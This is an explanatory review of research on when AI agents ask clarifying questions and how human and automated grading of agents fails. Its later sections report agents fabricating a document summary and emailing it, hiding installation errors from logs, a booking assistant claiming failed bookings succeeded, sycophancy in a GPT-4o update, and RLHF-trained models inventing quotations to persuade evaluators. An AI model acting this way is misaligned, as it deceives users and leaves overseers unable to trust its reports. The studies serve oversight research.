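When several objects fit an instruction such as "delete the old one", agents usually picked a plausible candidate and acted on it. They acted slightly less often than when the target was clear, but the risk warranted a much larger reduction.

The last two rows are more worrying because the agents acted almost as often on a shared system as on a contained one. A mistake on a shared system does far more harm, so by the rule above an agent should demand much more certainty before acting there. Ji and colleagues note that this part of the instruction had only two levels, which makes it a weaker test than the four levels of target clarity. They also used fairly small or cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger agents may be more careful.

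Agents asked more often as the target became less clear. Ji and colleagues explain that an unclear target is easy to ask about, because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the person means. A warning about possible damage gives the agent no specific fact to ask for.

How often an agent asked depended on both the model and the scaffold. Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in the OpenCode scaffold and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode but 31.8% in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex offers a clearer way to ask the user questions. If so, some of the apparent poor judgement in OpenCode is due to a missing tool.

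### Gaps that leave no trace

Nobody had told the date-parser agent to keep American dates working. Missing rules like this are hard to notice because the job looks complete without them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harder they are to notice than other missing information. It covers 48 command-line and office tasks, each in one complete version and six in which the goal, the context (the inputs and sources the agent needs) or the constraints (rules about what it may touch) are ambiguous or missing. Five models each ran in four scaffolds, three times on each version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A program checked whether the agent finished the task and obeyed all the original rules, including any that the instruction had left out.

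| What was missing | Finished | Obeyed the rules | Both | Estimated gain from answering the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | +24.1 points |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | +9.6 points |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | +3.2 points |

When a constraint was missing, agents finished as many tasks as before but broke a rule in every one. A good colleague would ask before touching something that others might depend on, so it seems fair to fail an agent for breaking a rule it never saw. This may seem harsh, and the American office would have made the same complaint.

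The last column is an estimate, because nobody answered the agents' questions. Whenever a run contained a question, Huang and colleagues replaced its result with the same agent's average on the complete version of the task:

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[C\,(F - J)\right]$$

C is 1 if the agent asked something and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the agent's success rate when it has all the information. The estimate is generous because it assumes that asking one question gets the agent all the missing information.

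It also gives a rough estimate of how often agents asked. With a missing constraint, every J was 0 and F averaged about 0.77, so a gain of 3.2 points means agents asked in about 4% of runs. The same calculation for a missing goal gives about 31%. An agent can hardly start without a goal, so it notices the gap, but it has no reason to stop over a missing constraint unless it has learned to ask what else its changes might affect.

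### Why grading favours guessing

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that language models rarely ask questions because of how raters compare replies. When one reply answers a request and the other asks a question about it, the answer looks more helpful, even if it rests on an assumption that would not suit half the people who might have sent the request. The rater never learns what the user would have replied to the question or how good the next answer would have been.

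Automatic grades can have the same effect, because a test suite passes both lucky guesses and well-informed solutions. If nobody in the training environment can reply, asking questions only uses up steps, so reinforcement learning will discourage it. Demonstrations add to the problem when the demonstrator already knows the missing fact and so never looks it up.

### Labelling after the next turn

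Zhang and colleagues therefore judge a question by what happens after the user replies:

1. The model writes several clarifying questions and one direct answer to a request such as a question about "football", which means different sports to different people.
2. A simulated user for each meaning replies to each clarifying question.
3. The model answers each user in the light of the reply.
4. Each clarifying question scores the share of users who got the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share who wanted that answer. If there is a tie, the direct answer wins, because it takes less of the user's time.

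If two people mean different sports, a direct answer can satisfy only one and scores 0.5, while a question that separates the two meanings can score 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favour the better reply in pairs of better and worse replies, without training a separate reward model.

The experiment used short factual questions that people typed into Google, with answers that annotators collected. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, which measure how well the model's answers matched the full set of answers that the different users wanted.

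| Behaviour | How training scored the replies | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | Imitation only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks | Imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks | Reward model for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks | Right answers after the user replied | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses | Right answers after the user replied | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

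Scoring questions after the reply worked better than using the ordinary reward model, by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The reward model had learned from millions of comparisons of single replies, and using it with Llama 3 led to slightly worse questions than imitation alone.

The simulated users may have made asking look better than it is, because GPT-4 played them and knew the answer each one wanted. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it. Asking raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 even on questions with only one annotated answer, where there was supposedly nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues explain this gain by saying that clarifying questions help a model recall the right answer in general.

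The models learned what to ask better than when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask or answer asked a question for about 56% of requests. Its choices matched human labels of whether a request was ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising when its direct answer was already correct, at 61.9% compared with 55.4% for chance. That may be the more useful skill, since an ambiguous request doesn't need clarifying if nearly everyone means the same thing by it.

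### Rewarding information

Another way to value a question is to measure how much it reduces uncertainty. If Y is the unknown fact, information gain is the drop in its entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

$$\text{gain}(q) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{reply}}\left[H(Y \mid \text{reply})\right], \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

In the port example, the clone assigns a probability of 70% to 5432 and 30% to 5433, so its uncertainty is 0.88 bits. Asking for the port removes all of that uncertainty, while asking who started the project removes none unless that person always chose the same port. A reward based on information gain is a step grade for questions, so it credits a useful question even when the remaining gaps cause the task to fail, as in the example with four missing facts.

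However, the most informative question isn't always the most useful one. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of ten equally likely wordings to use for a log message, and also doesn't know whether to run a command on the test system or the live one. The wording carries 3.3 bits of uncertainty and the system only 1 bit, but a wrong guess about the system could be disastrous. An agent rewarded for each bit it gains would ask about the wording first. Weighting the information gain by the harm an error would cause fixes this, if someone can estimate that harm.

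Zhang and colleagues tested a variant of this reward that ranked questions by how much probability the model gave to the right answer after the user replied, rather than by whether the model's answer was right. This variant scored 27.2 with Llama 2, 35.9 with Llama 3 and 31.5 with Gemma. All three scores were lower than those from ranking by right answers, though Llama 3's was only 0.6 points lower. A question can raise the probability of the right answer without changing which answer the model gives.

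### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, look several turns ahead. To score a reply m, they let a model that plays the user continue the conversation from that point, several times over, and average the results:

$$\text{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\left[R^*(\text{conversation})\right]$$

$$R^* = R_{\text{task}} - \min\left(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\, 1\right) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

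R_task measures how good the final document, program or solution is. The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Asking a question adds to that text, so it increases the penalty. R_judge is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes one that, without being asked, also converts everything to lower case and drops common words. The alternative reply asks how the user wants such details handled. A judge that rates only helpfulness scores the code higher. A program that checks only the immediate result gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the other reply contains no code. The reward that accounts for the next two or three turns is clearly higher for the questions.

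Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o-mini playing the users. They compared the trained model with the untrained model and with a copy whose instructions encouraged it to ask questions. Mathematics scores were 11.0% for the untrained model, 12.5% with the instructions and 16.5% with online DPO, in which the model trains on its own newly generated conversations. The shares of programming problems solved were 9.3%, 11.0% and 13.0%, respectively. Instructions alone helped less than training, partly because the model also asked unnecessary questions.

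Training didn't remove that fault. On a separate set of questions about short texts, the trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% for the untrained model. But it also asked about 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. Whether that is progress depends on the penalties, but it probably is with those from the first example, which were 10 for an error and 1 for asking for clarification.

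Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. People using the assistant that only had instructions to ask took longest, and one of them complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A CollabLLM user also said that it asked for information they had already given.

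### Training an agent to ask

Zhang's and Wu's models hold conversations without tools. Trinh and colleagues trained an agent, Qwen3 32B, on HiL-Bench itself, using reinforcement learning on 120 tasks from one domain at a time. The reward depends on the agent's questions, not on whether it solves the task. Each question that targets an open gap adds 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracts 0.1. At the end, the share of gaps that the agent asked about is added to the reward. For example, an agent that fills three of four gaps and asks one irrelevant question receives 3 × 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.55.

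Training improved both precision and recall on 30 unseen tasks in each domain, and the agent solved more tasks. An agent trained only on SQL became better at asking in programming, and one trained only on programming became better at asking in SQL, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve by itself.

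The experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation. Both domains use the same question tool with the same judge behind it, and every task has at least three gaps. An agent could learn from the SQL tasks that something is always missing and that narrow questions get answers, which would help it just as much in programming. Testing it on tasks with nothing missing would show whether it had learned to recognise when information is missing or just to assume that it always is.

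The reward also makes questions cheap. In a task with four gaps, a good question earns 0.3 at once and adds 0.25 to the final share, while a bad one costs 0.1. Asking therefore pays whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a gap:

$$0.55\,p - 0.1\,(1 - p) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.154$$

At that threshold, an agent would ask five or six irrelevant questions for every useful one. This doesn't matter with a simulated human, but an engineer would soon switch the feature off. Developers can raise the penalty to match how disruptive an interruption really is.

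The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find* describes another study, in which researchers gave 22 models pictures that they could not interpret without help, for example because a block hid the object. Almost none of the models asked anyone to move the block. Some seemed more willing to ask, but they were just as likely to make absurd requests, such as rewinding a video when the picture was a sketch. The researchers then trained two small models with GRPO, giving more reward for a right answer than for a request for help. Both then outperformed all 22 models but still solved fewer than 40% of the tasks.

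### Knowing when to stop

An agent can also gather too much. Claude Opus 4.6 used two to five times as many tokens on HiL-Bench's SQL tasks as the other models. In most of its failures involving tool use, it kept exploring the database and never ran the query that would have answered the question. More searching doesn't help if only a person knows the missing fact. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports a similar result from DiscoBench, a set of 211 research tasks with ambiguous points along the way. Agents that kept searching often did worse than agents that guessed. The best of eleven models got 43.1% of the answers right when nothing warned it about the ambiguity.

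In principle, the agent should stop when no further question or search, or series of them, is worth the effort. *CaRT* (2025), short for Counterfactuals and Reasoning for Termination, trains a model to do this on pairs of nearly identical trajectories. In one, the model has learned enough to decide, and in the other, a small change means that it hasn't. The model learns to explain why it should stop in the first case and continue in the second. Because the two trajectories otherwise match, it can't rely on a shortcut such as always stopping after five questions. The method improved efficiency and success in simulated medical diagnosis and in mathematics, compared with other fine-tuning methods.

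For the date parser, such a pair might differ in a single search result. If the search for callers shows only the company's own office, the agent can go ahead. If it also shows an import with an unexplained name, the agent should find out what it is. Whoever writes or generates these pairs has to decide how much information is enough.

### Would agents ask real people well?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated people, who are unusually good at answering. The simulated person in HiL-Bench is always available, replies at once and knows every missing fact. It never misremembers or changes its mind, though an engineer might do either. An agent trained on such perfect replies gets no practice at doubting an answer.

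In other ways the simulation is too strict. HiL-Bench's tool returns only one fact per question and rejects broad questions, whereas an engineer who hears "Is there anything I should know about the parser?" might mention the American office. The judge also rejected about 9% of valid questions in a check against human labels. Training on this tool could teach an agent to ask narrow questions one at a time when a person would rather answer them all in one message.

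Pu and colleagues gave agents incomplete versions of long tasks and let them question a model that simulated the user. The agents differed most in how good their questions were, how often they asked unnecessarily, and whether they misread the replies.

CollabLLM's study is the best evidence from real users, and it is encouraging because a model trained only with simulated users also pleased real ones. But the participants were paid to write short texts with the assistant and had nothing else to do. An engineer who has handed over a two-hour job is busy with something else and may not see a question until the next morning.

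People also answer less carefully when an agent asks too often. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic treats this as a sign of fatigue, though many of the requests were surely harmless. Someone who has approved thirty requests in a row may also approve one that would delete the wrong database.

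## When do human grades mislead?

Graders make mistakes even when they aren't tired. *Learning from Human Preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) describes how OpenAI researchers taught a simulated robot to grasp an object by asking people which of two video clips showed the better attempt. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so it only seemed to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

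The robot happened to find a position that earned good grades, without having any concept of a grader. An agent that writes code and reports has many more ways to look successful without succeeding, and most are harder to spot than a misplaced hand.

### Convincing but wrong

The robot's graders had a poor camera angle. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead tested graders who could see all the work but had little time. The researchers chose tasks with known answers so they could compare the graders' judgements with the truth before and after training.

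In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program for a contest-style problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the model had produced the work before or after training.

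Wen and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning with three different rewards. Two were reward models for the question task, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two replies. The programming task had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

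| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Judgements of answers and arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions | Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' work was hardly more likely to be correct. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the increase. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, which is worse than random guessing.

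Their comments suggest how this happened. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, wrong programs could pass all three to five. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made errors hard to find by reading. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator caught the error only in the untrained model's program. On the question task, the trained model contradicted itself less and invented more convincing evidence. It defended one wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator gave those figures as a reason for agreeing.

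The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Yet between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the model was trained than before.

### How far does this result reach?

The time limit matters a great deal because evaluators had three minutes to check passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take an ordinary reader about fifteen minutes to read. The experiment therefore shows how hurried people judge work that they could in principle verify. Users who click a thumbs-up button are probably even more hurried, but an expert with several hours might not be fooled.

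The programming result came from training without human grades. Wen and colleagues justify the reward they used instead by noting that evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and that the reward matched evaluators' judgements nearly as well as evaluators matched one another. The reward is still a crude stand-in for a person, but many coding agents now train in a similar way, on test suites that cover only part of what the code should do.

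The summary of the training data raises another doubt, because it lists the model's input for the question task as the question and the answer options, without the passage. If the list is complete, the model had to defend answers about a text it couldn't see, and could do little but invent quotations. But Wen and colleagues describe arguments that quote real fragments of the passage, so the list may be abbreviated. This doubt doesn't affect the programming result.

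A control experiment supports their explanation. Wen and colleagues trained the models again, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. On 160 of the original problems, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. The models could therefore improve at the tasks, and reinforcement learning alone doesn't make errors persuasive. On the question task, evaluators were often unsure about the models' arguments, because the training hadn't rewarded clear explanations.

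The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each had about 7 billion parameters and are now about three years old. Current models can solve many more of the tasks, so they may gain more reward by being right, but they can also write more persuasive errors. The percentages come from one experiment with hurried evaluators, but training exploits whatever graders fail to check, regardless of the model's size.

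### When the grader sees only part of the work

Wen's evaluators could have found the errors with more time. Someone grading an agent often can't find its errors however long she takes, because she sees its final report and perhaps a log, but not the web pages it read or every command it ran.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects agent failures, including one in which GPT-5.5 had to summarise a project document and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document, but made up a work plan, a list of collaborators and a deadline of 26 June, and sent them. Someone who read only the email would have had no reason to object.

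Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what training does in such cases. Let G be the true value of a trajectory τ. The grader sees only part of it, o, and has a belief B about which trajectories could have produced what she sees. She grades τ by the average value of those possibilities:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim B(\cdot \mid o)}\left[G(\tau')\right]$$

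If the reward model learns from her comparisons as though she had seen everything, then even unlimited data will lead training to the policy with the highest average G_obs, which may not have the highest average G. The gap between them can go either way:

$$E^{+} = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad\qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

E⁺ is how much she overestimates the work and E⁻ how much she underestimates it. Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two faults, each by comparison with the policy that is really best:

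- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent increases the average overestimate, and its work looks better as a result.
- **Overjustification:** the agent reduces the average underestimate, but its work is worth less as a result.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. As an example of overjustification, Lang and colleagues describe a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work. The supervisor learns more about the work, but they have no time left to plan what comes next.

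Lang and colleagues also prove that if the policy that looks best is not the best, and the best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They assume that the same trajectory always gives the grader the same view.

### Hiding an error message, with numbers

In the paper's main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card, and the grader sees only the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can install CUDA (Nvidia's software for running programs on the card) with errors shown, install it with a command that hides any error messages, or stop.

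Suppose the drivers are worth 1 point, a working CUDA installation adds 10, a failure that appears in the log costs 5, and a hidden failure costs 6. If CUDA fails with its errors hidden, the log shows only that the drivers work, exactly as if the agent had stopped. Suppose the grader thinks there is a 50% chance that such a log conceals a failure. On average, she values it at:

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 - 6) = -2$$

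A failure she can see is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the failure therefore looks 2 points better than showing it, but it's really 1 point worse.

The table gives the average value of each policy in two situations. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the grader has the 50% suspicion just described. In the second, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the grader is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

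| After the drivers, the agent | True value, first situation | Value to the grader | True value, second situation | Value to the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA, errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In the first situation, the best policy shows its errors and is worth 3.5, but training selects a policy that hides its errors, because that policy appears to be worth 4.5. The average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5, an increase called deceptive inflation.

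More suspicion would prevent this. If q is the probability the grader gives to a hidden failure, hiding stops paying once a silent log looks worse than a visible failure:

$$1 - 6q < -4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{5}{6}$$

The grader would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log means failure. But that much suspicion causes the opposite fault in the second situation. CUDA will almost certainly fail to install, so the agent should stop, but stopping produces a silent log, which the suspicious grader rates at −4.4. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt the installation with its errors shown, because that at least proves it is hiding nothing. The agent loses 3.5 points through this fault, which is called overjustification.

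Lang and colleagues then gave the training procedure information about what the grader could see and what she believed. In small simulations with a simulated grader, this led to the best policy in three of four cases, one of them by luck. It failed in the first situation in the table, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors. The grader's comparisons therefore can't show how the two outcomes differ in value, however many she makes and however they are analyzed.

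The model assumes that the grader's suspicion stays fixed while the agent changes, which may be too pessimistic. Lang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational grader who knew the agent's policy exactly would not have this problem, because she would know how often its silent logs conceal failures. Real engineers fall between these two cases. They usually learn that an agent hides errors after a few bad surprises, and by then they may also distrust logs that are silent because nothing failed.

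A partial view can also make good work look bad. GPT-5.5 officially scored 45.1% on MyPCBench, a set of desktop tasks, but it scored 85.0% when Hu and colleagues gave an automated judge the terminal output and tool results as well as the screenshots. The higher figure also counts the best of three attempts, so only part of the difference comes from the fuller view. An agent that works through the command line leaves few screenshots. If developers trained it on grades based on screenshots, it might learn to click through windows just to leave evidence, which would be an example of overjustification.

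### Do people agree about a trajectory?

Giving graders the whole record lets them see what they would otherwise miss, but it leaves them with a lot to read. If two people grade the same record differently, what the agent learns depends on whose grade it receives.

Hu and colleagues had ten graduate students mark every rubric item for an agent's work as passed or failed, using the full record of actions and screenshots. For three agents, a second student independently marked 30% of the trajectories. The two students agreed on whether the agent had completed the task in 89.2% to 98.6% of cases. These percentages are partly inflated because the agents failed most tasks, and two people who reject nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. This is still high on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance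 and 1 means perfect agreement.

Graders are less certain to agree on where a failure began. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked 22 computer science graduate students to find the root cause in records of failed tasks. It defined the root cause as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave three annotators a very similar task.

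| Study | What people judged | Average length | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Whether the agent completed the task | – | 89.2–98.6% (kappa 0.77–0.88) |
| Qi and colleagues | Failing step, customer service | 29 steps | kappa 0.91 |
| Qi and colleagues | Failing step, coding | 120 steps | kappa 0.67 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing step, five kinds of task | 156 steps | 40.3% |

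The annotators had so many steps to choose from that they would almost never agree by chance, so 40.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.4. This is much lower than Qi's result for coding, and length alone can't explain the difference. It is probably partly because many of Zhang's records come from teams of agents that give one another instructions. The annotators had to decide whether the fault lay in an instruction or in how another agent carried it out, and they agreed on the responsible role in only 66.1% of pairs.

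In most disagreements, the chosen steps weren't close together. Half the pairs chose steps within five of each other, but 38.1% chose steps more than 20 apart. In one trajectory, an agent recorded nightly room prices as two-night prices. A later check fixed a separate mistake in the food and activities budget but left the lodging total wrong. Under Zhang's definition, the root cause is the step that recorded the prices incorrectly. A reader of the record might notice the error only in the final itinerary and blame the choice of hotel or the check that missed the error.

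Such delays are common. In the failures that Hu and colleagues annotated, the error became visible a median of 17 steps after the step that caused it. A long record also contains many errors that aren't decisive. In 50 failed trajectories, Qi and colleagues found an average of 7.6 errors each, only one of which was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the others, so a grader can't judge a mistake until she has read what the agent did about it.

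### What this means for step grades

The 40.3% puts a ceiling on how accurate these annotators were. Suppose two equally skilled people choose independently, and each finds the true root cause with probability a. They agree whenever both are right, and sometimes when both make the same mistake, so:

$$a^2 \le 0.403 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \le 0.63$$

On average, then, a single annotator missed the root cause in at least 37% of cases. If an engineer marked one step as the mistake in each failed job with that accuracy, training would often discourage a harmless step instead of the real mistake. An outcome grade is less precise, but it discourages every step in a failed job, including the real mistake. Misplaced marks average out over many jobs if they fall at random, but not if people tend to blame the step where an error becomes visible. The agent then learns to avoid the visible error rather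 than its cause.

Finding a root cause is harder than grading each step as right or wrong, since most steps are probably uncontroversial. Zhang and colleagues sent disagreements between annotators to experts and dropped 60 of 1,200 trajectories as unclear or poorly supported, so their final labels should be better than any single annotator's. A company can do the same, but several people would have to read every trajectory.

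Reading a full record can take hours. Those in LongRCA Bench average about 182,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 words, which takes two hours to read at 250 words a minute. The coding records average 450,000 characters, or about five hours. These figures are closer to the time a full check would take than to the time anyone spent, because people can skim and Zhang's annotators had model-written summaries to help them navigate. The AutoLibra researchers spent less than five minutes commenting on each trajectory, which would rarely be enough to trace an error to its source.

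It therefore seems better for people to judge whether the agent completed the task, using a rubric and the full record, than to mark steps in long trajectories. Step grades for long tasks can be calculated instead, as in Choudhury's method, which averages the results that follow each action. People can reliably locate mistakes in short tasks, such as those in the customer-service records with a kappa of 0.91.

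Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. In Wen's study, different evaluators' judgements of the same program correlated at 0.63, but judgements correlated with the program's actual correctness at only 0.49. If the evaluators had made their mistakes independently, their judgements would have correlated with each other at only about 0.24 (0.49²). They must have shared many of their mistakes, probably because they wrote similar simple tests. Hiring more evaluators of the same kind and taking a majority vote would correct few of those errors.

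### When users give the grades

Companies can use their users' ratings instead of paying reviewers. These ratings are free and come in enormous numbers, but users see only part of the work, spend little time on it and have their own reasons for liking an answer.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the users when that earned better ratings. For example, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. This is deceptive inflation, because the simulated users rated the assistant without seeing the error.

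Some of the behaviour would also be hard to find by sampling conversations. When only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly change. The experiment shows what training for approval can produce, but the users were played by language models, some of which Williams and colleagues designed to be easy to manipulate. Real users are more varied, and companies combine user ratings with other rewards.

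OpenAI had a case with real users the following year. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become markedly sycophantic, praising poor ideas and validating users' doubts and anger. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

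Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded.

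OpenAI's account doesn't prove that the ratings caused the change. The update also changed how the model used memory and included newer data, and OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have produced the result. No outsider has been able to repeat the training without the ratings.

A chatbot's user can at least read the whole answer before rating it, but an agent's user often rates the work before its effects appear. The engineer who clicked "success" on the date parser did so before anyone in the American office had opened a file. If that click had been used for training right away, the agent would have learned from it before the office complained.

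## Can critics and automated judges make grading more reliable?

A critic, a model that writes descriptions of faults, might have alerted the engineer to the American import before she clicked "success" on the date parser. An automated judge might have graded the work in her place. Developers can also change when an agent gets approval, or ask it to provide evidence with its work.

### A critic beside the human grader

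*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic built at OpenAI. CriticGPT reads a request and the code that ChatGPT wrote for it, then lists the problems it finds. Contractors created training data by inserting subtle bugs into code and describing each one as if they had caught it in a review. They also compared critiques, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write more of the kind they preferred.

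Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code that contained ChatGPT's own mistakes. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than people paid to review code. But it reported some bugs that didn't exist, and a reviewer who believes a false alarm may reject good work. Reviewers who used CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms, so they helped mainly by removing bugs it had wrongly reported.

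Those reviews covered pieces of code that a person could read in one sitting. A critic could save much more time on an agent's records. An average coding record in LongRCA Bench takes about five hours to read. If a critic lists six possible faults and each takes ten minutes to check, the engineer needs only an hour, but she checks only what the critic listed.

There is less evidence on whether assistance helps people grade long work. Annotators in LongRCA Bench had model-written summaries and still often disagreed. DeepSeek's experts had a judge's analyses of the proofs they scored. To measure how much such help adds, researchers would have to compare graders with and without it on the same trajectories, using trajectories whose correct grades are known.

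A critique is most useful when the grader can confirm it quickly. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a research agent builds a benchmark and judges review it. One judge noticed that the agent had cited a chapter of a causal inference textbook, but the file it had saved was an exact copy of a university web page. A grader could confirm this by opening the file. The agent and the judge were both Muse Spark 1.1, so a model can catch some of its own faults when it reviews the work in a separate role.

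### Can a judge notice one wrong detail?

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests automated judges on long desktop tasks. Professional annotators wrote pairs of nearly identical instructions and recorded themselves doing both tasks. Each recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other. In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the annotator draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it as requested.

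This design makes the failures look as competent as the successes. One judge, given the recordings without any instruction, labeled about 99% of them successful. A judge given the instruction but only the final screenshot did no better than guessing, so these tasks can't be graded from the last screen alone.

The benchmark has 1,373 items, and a typical recording has 121 steps. Lù and colleagues had three other models judge the items eight times each, and put the 528 items with the most wrong verdicts into a hard set. The table shows how three judges performed on this set. The last two columns, calculated with Bayes' rule, give the share of accepted trajectories that would be successful for an agent that succeeds 50% of the time and for one that succeeds 10% of the time.

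| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Accepted work that is right, agent at 50% | Accepted work that is right, agent at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 88% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without tools | 93.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 21% |

The best judge, GPT-5.5, averaged 80.9% over the two kinds of item. It would still be a poor filter for a weak agent, because more than half of the trajectories it accepted would be failures. Developers who train on accepted trajectories should therefore prefer a judge that rejects failures, even if it also rejects some successes. The last two columns overstate the problem for ordinary use, because the failures in this set are near misses chosen for their difficulty. On the easier items, GPT-5.5 averaged 92.6%.

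Results were mixed when the judge could search the trajectory with tools instead of receiving it all at once. GPT-5.5's score rose from 68.6% to 80.9%, while Qwen's fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. The two setups also differed in the surrounding software and in how the judge saw the screenshots. With tools, GPT-5.5 opened an average of only 12 screenshots per trajectory, so its result depended on choosing the right ones.

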